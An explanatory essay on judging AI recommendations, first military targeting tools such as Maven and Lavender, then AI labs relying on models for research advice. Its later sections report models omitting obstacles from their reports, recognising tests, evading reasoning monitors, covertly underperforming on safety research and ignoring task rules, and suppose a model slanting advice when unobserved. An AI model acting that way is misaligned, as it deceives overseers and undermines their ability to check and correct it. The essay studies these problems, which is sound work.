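An exercise can provide the ground truth that is missing in combat, because the organisers know what they put in the field. They can count the launchers Maven found, the launchers it missed and the tractors it mistook for launchers. They can also randomly assign Maven to some teams and compare their mistakes with those of the teams without it. The organisers know whether a recommendation was correct even if a team rejected it, which avoids the problem of selective labels.

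As with sepsis alerts, however, the share of flags that are right depends on how common real targets are. Suppose the organisers of an exercise hide 100 rocket launchers and 100 lorries, and the system flags 90 of the launchers and five of the lorries, so 95% of its flags are right. In a real region with 100 launchers and 10,000 lorries, only 15% of its flags would be right at the same rates. Reporting only the 95% would greatly overstate how far an analyst could trust a flag. If the organisers report the share of launchers flagged and the share of lorries flagged, a commander can recalculate for a real region.

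Those rates may also change in combat. A real enemy hides its launchers in ways the organisers didn't expect and learns which disguises work. Soldiers playing civilians don't behave like families trying to escape a war. The organisers also know for certain who is playing the enemy, which may be the hardest thing to establish in a real village. DOT&E reports similar limits in its own weapons tests, including safety restrictions, test ranges that can't reproduce realistic conditions, and too little coverage of arctic and tropical environments.

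The military could fill part of the gap by running a silent trial on live video and comparing the model's output with what analysts concluded after days of further intelligence. The video would include real civilians and real disguises, but the ground truth would again be the analysts' opinion.

### Thirty days and a five-minute video

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that aren't set by law. The strategy set July as the deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and hadn't said how the projects were going.

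A presidential memorandum in June repeated the demand for rapid deployment. It also called for AI to be reliable and controllable, but according to Kane and Chaudhry, it did not assign an office or any money to ensure this.

In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record", with its own place in the Pentagon's long-term budget, by the end of September. In the passage of his memo that CSIS quotes, Feinberg justifies the order by the need to keep a "data-driven decision advantage" but sets no accuracy requirement for Maven. The office that runs Maven has since changed its name to the Super Intelligence Office, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

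Companies that want to sell the Pentagon other AI tools can start with a short video. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, Stanley recommends Tradewinds, an online marketplace where a five-minute video satisfies the requirement for competition. He said this and other flexible methods had cut the time to choose a vendor from months to days. The seller chooses what the video shows, but the video may be good enough for deciding which products to test. A vendor still needs permission to run its software on military networks. Stanley said the whole process could take 18 months and that his office was trying to shorten every step.

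Someone also has to judge what the videos show. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some agencies had trouble getting technical experts to evaluate AI companies' proposals. The agencies GAO spoke to didn't regularly collect and share what they had learned from earlier purchases.

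### The office that tests weapons

The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, distinguishes between developmental and operational testing. Developmental tests check whether a system meets its design requirements. In operational tests, which DOT&E oversees, troops use the system in conditions as close to combat as possible. For Maven, a developmental test might count how many launchers the software recognises, and an operational test might count how many wrong targets a tired team approves.

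DOT&E published 28 evaluations of military systems in the 2025 financial year. In 10 of them, it lacked the data for a full assessment. It could judge the effectiveness of 11 systems and found four (36%) fully effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. This sample is too small to show that weapons are getting worse. If the true rate were still 53%, chance alone would produce four or fewer out of 11 about one year in five.

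Maven isn't named in DOT&E's list of the 173 systems it was overseeing in September 2025. The Pentagon hadn't yet ordered that Maven become a program of record, so its absence may not have been a mistake, but it had already been used in combat for years. DOT&E says that measuring the performance and risks of AI systems will take more expertise in software and data analysis.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instead ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number had risen to 45 by September. He also closed units within the office, including one that covered emerging technologies. That unit had sponsored Freeman and Kerr's research on how to test AI, *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving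 Systems* (2024).

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, concluded that the cuts had left the office less able to oversee tests. Staff told the auditors that they had to cover more programmes, including some outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. GAO identified this greater risk but did not identify a case in which it had happened. The number of systems on the oversight list had fallen from 265 to 173 in a year, though some of those removed had finished testing or been cancelled. The list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new technology, though the law doesn't explicitly require the office to oversee programmes on that route.

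### Learning in use or testing first

The Pentagon justifies speed by arguing that waiting is dangerous too. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Hegseth said in November 2025. While testers study a new tool, troops must use the old ones, and the analysts in the 2024 comparison also misidentified 16% of objects. Stanley says commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now get them in minutes with possible targets marked. He also says Maven's users rework it to improve it, which they couldn't do with a tool still in the laboratory. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) also called on the Pentagon to update its testing policies to support faster modernisation.

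Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers had to be removed, but they object that the Pentagon hasn't put in place the staff, rules and testing facilities that rapid adoption needs. They worry that officers will defer to fluent recommendations with precise coordinates. They also expect that troops who don't know when a model fails may stop using it. As evidence of unreliability, they cite a test in which leading language models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. That test dates from 2025 and didn't involve Maven or its data, so it provides little evidence about the targets Maven recommends now.

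The argument for improving software while it is in use is strongest for faults that users can see. If Maven is slow, crashes or labels a bridge as a tank, an analyst will notice and somebody can fix it. But if the software and the analyst both mistake a wedding for a meeting of fighters, the analyst won't learn from the mistake, and nobody will correct the software, unless an investigation finds it and someone passes the finding back. Rapid fielding therefore needs better outcome records than slow fielding does. The Pentagon has published no such records for Maven, though it may have secret ones.

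Changing the models Maven uses adds to the need for testing. In early 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over limits on how it could use Claude, and ordered its contractors to remove the model from their military products. In May it raised the number of companies cleared to supply advanced AI to its most secret networks from one to eight. Any evidence from the Iran campaign about Maven with Claude applies less to Maven with another company's model.

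The military could test every new model within the 30 days on a collection of images and scenarios with planted targets, kept secret to reduce the risk of leakage. Even if a model made no serious mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen cases, by the 3/n rule that result would be consistent with up to 13 wrong targets in a campaign the size of the one in Iran. The collection would also soon need new disguises for its targets. But the test would give commanders a current accuracy figure, which the public evidence lacks.

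### The sample check in Gaza

Israel reportedly used an accuracy figure to decide whether to rely on an AI targeting system. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published six Israeli intelligence officers' account of Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and judged that 90% were linked to Hamas, and that the army then approved widespread use of the system's lists.

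The sample was random, so with 300 people the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way. But the staff judged accuracy by their own reading of the intelligence, and a link to Hamas doesn't by itself make someone a lawful target. The officers said the system had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. If 10% of those were errors, 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. The officers also said the number marked depended on where the army set the threshold, so the 90% might not have held after the threshold changed.

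The reported check measured what share of the people Lavender marked were wrongly marked, but some later accounts misstate the figure. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* gives Lavender a "10% false positive rate", which would normally mean that it marked one in ten of the people with no link to an armed group, or almost 200,000 people in a population of about two million.

The Israeli military disputed the account. It said it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. The officers said they had often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Records of how long analysts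 took and how many names they rejected would help show which account is more accurate, but the military doesn't seem to have published any.

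## AI developers taking research advice from their own models

An AI laboratory can sometimes check a research recommendation within a day, whereas armed forces may never learn whether a targeting recommendation was right. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have more ideas for experiments than computing power to run them, so they must choose which to run next, and they can ask a model for advice. If it recommends a new way to train an image classifier, the laboratory can train one that way and measure its accuracy. Developers also choose which proposals to fund for safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm. If a model recommends a project on controlling systems more capable than today's, it may take years to learn whether that was a good choice.

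Researchers have evaluated models' research advice by comparing it with experimental results and with experts' opinions, and by judging the research that models produced on their own. The best models chose experiments more efficiently than experts when a problem had a clear measure of success. But they agreed with experts about safety proposals only slightly more often than they would have by chance, and their open-ended research fell short of human work.

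### Picking the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a language model could pick the better of two research methods, such as two ways to trick a chatbot into giving forbidden answers. This matters when a laboratory has time to try only one. Each pair came from a conference paper that had compared both methods on the same benchmarks (standard tests), and the right answer was the method that won on more of them.

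Because this was a backtest, the researchers had to guard against leakage. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one method published after 1 June 2024, when the training data for their main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, ended. They trained the model further on 6,000 older pairs, limited its searches to papers from before the cutoff, and kept results out of the descriptions. With this training and the search tool, it picked the winner 77% of the time. Without the extra training it scored about 52%, which suggests that it hadn't simply memorised the results.

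Researchers seldom publish ideas that fail, however, so published papers show results for a skewed sample of ideas. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested the system on 33 comparisons between an unpublished idea and a standard method. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The system got 21 right (63.6%). Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Always picking the new idea, or always picking the standard method, might also have scored above 50%, depending on which won more often.

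The comparison with people was small too. On 45 pairs about language models, the system picked 29 winners, and five researchers deciding by majority vote picked 22. A gap of seven could be due to chance. The researchers also spent only nine minutes on each judgement, much less than a laboratory would spend before committing months of work. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that smaller models with similar training matched or beat leading general models. It did not show how much they would help a team shortlist its own ideas.

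### Choosing one experiment after another

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight new problems in AI development, such as choosing training data. Each model proposed experiments, interpreted the results and decided what to try next, as researchers usually do. A separate coding agent wrote and ran the programs. Every model used the same coding agent, so none could make up for poor ideas with good programming.

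Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one AI chip. Twenty-four experts worked under the same limits, at least two on each problem, without using AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best expert attempt on each problem became the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn then calculated:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed to reach a score / computing time the model needed to reach it

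If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

This measure can exaggerate small differences. It compares how long two attempts took to reach the lower of their final scores, and counts the whole 40 hours for the attempt that finished lower. Suppose the model and the expert both improve quickly for 10 hours and then level off. The model's multiplier is 40/10, or 4, if it finishes slightly ahead, but 10/40, or 0.25, if it finishes slightly behind. Averaging over many attempts reduces this exaggeration, but the exaggeration may still help explain why the compute multiplier of leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts'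 have doubled only about every 15 months.

The models also had feedback that real research often lacks, because their proposals were scored on a validation set of examples similar to those in the final test. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld these scores and the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the fall wasn't statistically significant. No expert tried the harder version, so it is unclear whether people's performance would have dropped as much.

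The best experts were better than the models at telling a real improvement from chance. They began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored gains smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. A laboratory that took its advice might spend weeks building on a lucky result.

A language model also compared 540 of the models' final submissions with published research and found no new components. The experts' submissions contained none either. The test therefore covers skill in adjusting and combining known methods, which is valuable but different from inventing a method or choosing a problem worth solving. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar divide in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political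 scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### Agreeing with safety researchers

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested advice on which safety research to pursue. They had no results to score it against, so they used experts' preferences. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated them. Each proposal received scores from 1 to 5 from four researchers, who then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

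The experts often disagreed. Before discussion, their preferences between two proposals matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. After discussion, preferences held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues built the test from 92 pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time.

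The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, its true rate could be between about 50% and 70%. The other leading models scored as low as about 41%, and none was clearly better or worse than guessing.

As with OpenAI's test of medical chatbots, agreement with experts doesn't show who is right. A model could score low because it has poor judgement or because it disagrees with the experts for good reasons. The 77% also applies only to pairs with a clear favourite. Funders most want advice on close choices between two proposals, where the experts' agreement with each other was near chance.

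Some of the models' errors are clear without knowing which proposal was better. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, although the order has nothing to do with quality. The models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on 18 affected pairs rose by 17 points. A laboratory could easily correct for both faults.

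### Judging the finished research

A model that gives good advice at each step should be able to produce good research by following its own advice. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. The papers' authors, who knew the subject far better than most peer reviewers would, graded the results.

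The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The agents also ignored explicit rules on exploration time and paper length, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, who had also predicted limits to AI forecasting. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and graders may prefer an approach that resembles their own.

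A model's report on its own work can also mislead a laboratory, because a manager who reads only the summary may not learn what went wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that its two latest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

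### Why the results differ

The studies asked for different kinds of judgement and gave the models different amounts of feedback.

| Study | What the model had to do | Feedback while working | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Pick the better of two methods | None | Benchmark results |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Choose experiments on a set problem | Usually a score after each experiment | Final test score |
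| Baig and colleagues | Pick the better of two safety proposals | None | One expert's confident preference |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer an open research question | Its own experiments and AI reviews | Original authors' judgement |

In TasteVal, the score after each experiment helps a model abandon a bad idea, so it can do well even if many of its first guesses are wrong. A model that compares two safety proposals gets only one guess. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could also run experiments, but they worked on open research questions, which have no single score to improve. The two results are therefore compatible, and a laboratory shouldn't treat success at choosing experiments as evidence that a model can choose a research programme.

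Differences between the models can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 5.0 took both TasteVal and TASTE. It was about as efficient as the best experts on four of the TasteVal problems, but its choices between safety proposals were not clearly better than guesses.

For ordinary experiments, a laboratory could collect stronger evidence from its own work. It could log every recommendation and decide at random whether to run the model's choice or a researcher's. It could also avoid selective labels by running a random sample of the experiments that the model advised against. A failed experiment usually wastes only computing time, whereas a court can't release dangerous defendants at random to test a risk score.

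Much safety research offers no such check. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) distinguishes tasks with an easily verified number, such as resistance to known tricks, from questions such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Nobody can test that until the smarter models exist, and by then the laboratory may already rely on the technique. If the danger is a rare disaster that doesn't occur, the laboratory may never learn whether the research prevented it. Researchers can score substitute tasks, but someone still has to judge whether success on them will carry over.

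### When the adviser can recognise a test

A language model may behave differently if its instructions or surroundings look like a test. This makes a good record harder to interpret than it would be for a hurricane model, which produces the same forecast whether or not anyone will score it.

According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, although the two models performed similarly on most of its alignment evaluations, which check for unwanted behaviour. Similar scores alone can't show whether the newer model behaves as well as the older one everywhere or behaves worse when it doesn't recognise a test.

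Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a model slants its research advice. An honest model never does, while a dishonest one slants 5% of its answers when it predicts that nobody will check them, but none when it detects a test. The laboratory asks 200 test questions and finds no slanted answers.

| Share of tests the dishonest model recognises | Chance that it passes all 200 | Evidence for an honest model |
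|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0035% | 28,500 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.6% | 160 to 1 |
| 90% | 37% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 99% | 90% | 1.1 to 1 |

These rates are invented, but they show how quickly a clean record can lose value as evidence when recognition rises. At 99% recognition, the laboratory would need 2,000 questions to get the 2.7 to 1 ratio that 200 questions provide at 90%.

Counting how often a model says it is being tested gives only a rough estimate of how often it recognizes a test, because it may notice without saying so. Reading its written reasoning may not resolve this uncertainty either, because in some of OpenAI's tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read a model's reasoning.

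A track record earned under observation carries over to the cases that matter when the model can't distinguish them from the cases people score. The laboratory can get closer to this condition by scoring advice from ordinary work and selecting which advice to score only after the model has answered. If the model expects checks everywhere, its record should also hold for as long as the checks continue. But neither approach solves the problem for safety research, because a capable model could tell which answers people can check. It could give excellent advice on image classifiers and slanted advice on how closely to monitor its successors. Shulman's worry about a chatbot advising on the regulation of its own maker also applies here.

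A model that knows it is being tested could also look worse than it is. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses evidence that one model did worse on safety research than it could have, without making this obvious. A poor score on safety research may therefore reflect a model's willingness as well as its ability.

### What developers have published

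Developers have published measurements of their models' research ability but few rules for relying on the models' advice. According to a personal blog, *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, Anthropic compared the next steps its models proposed in real research sessions with the researchers' own. Claude Opus 4.7's proposals won 50% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos's won 60%. Each win reflects a judge's preference and doesn't show that the proposal led to a better result.

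The TASTE researchers, who work at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, write that a model could replace some of the feedback researchers give each other if it predicts experts' judgements well. They don't say how accurate its predictions would have to be.

OpenAI has a formal threshold for AI self-improvement, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released that it judged to have reached the "High" level. It responded with stronger safeguards and more monitoring. The threshold determines how carefully OpenAI must control the model, not whether its researchers should follow the model's advice. Neither company seems to have published a minimum score for such advice, or a log that compares past recommendations with their results.
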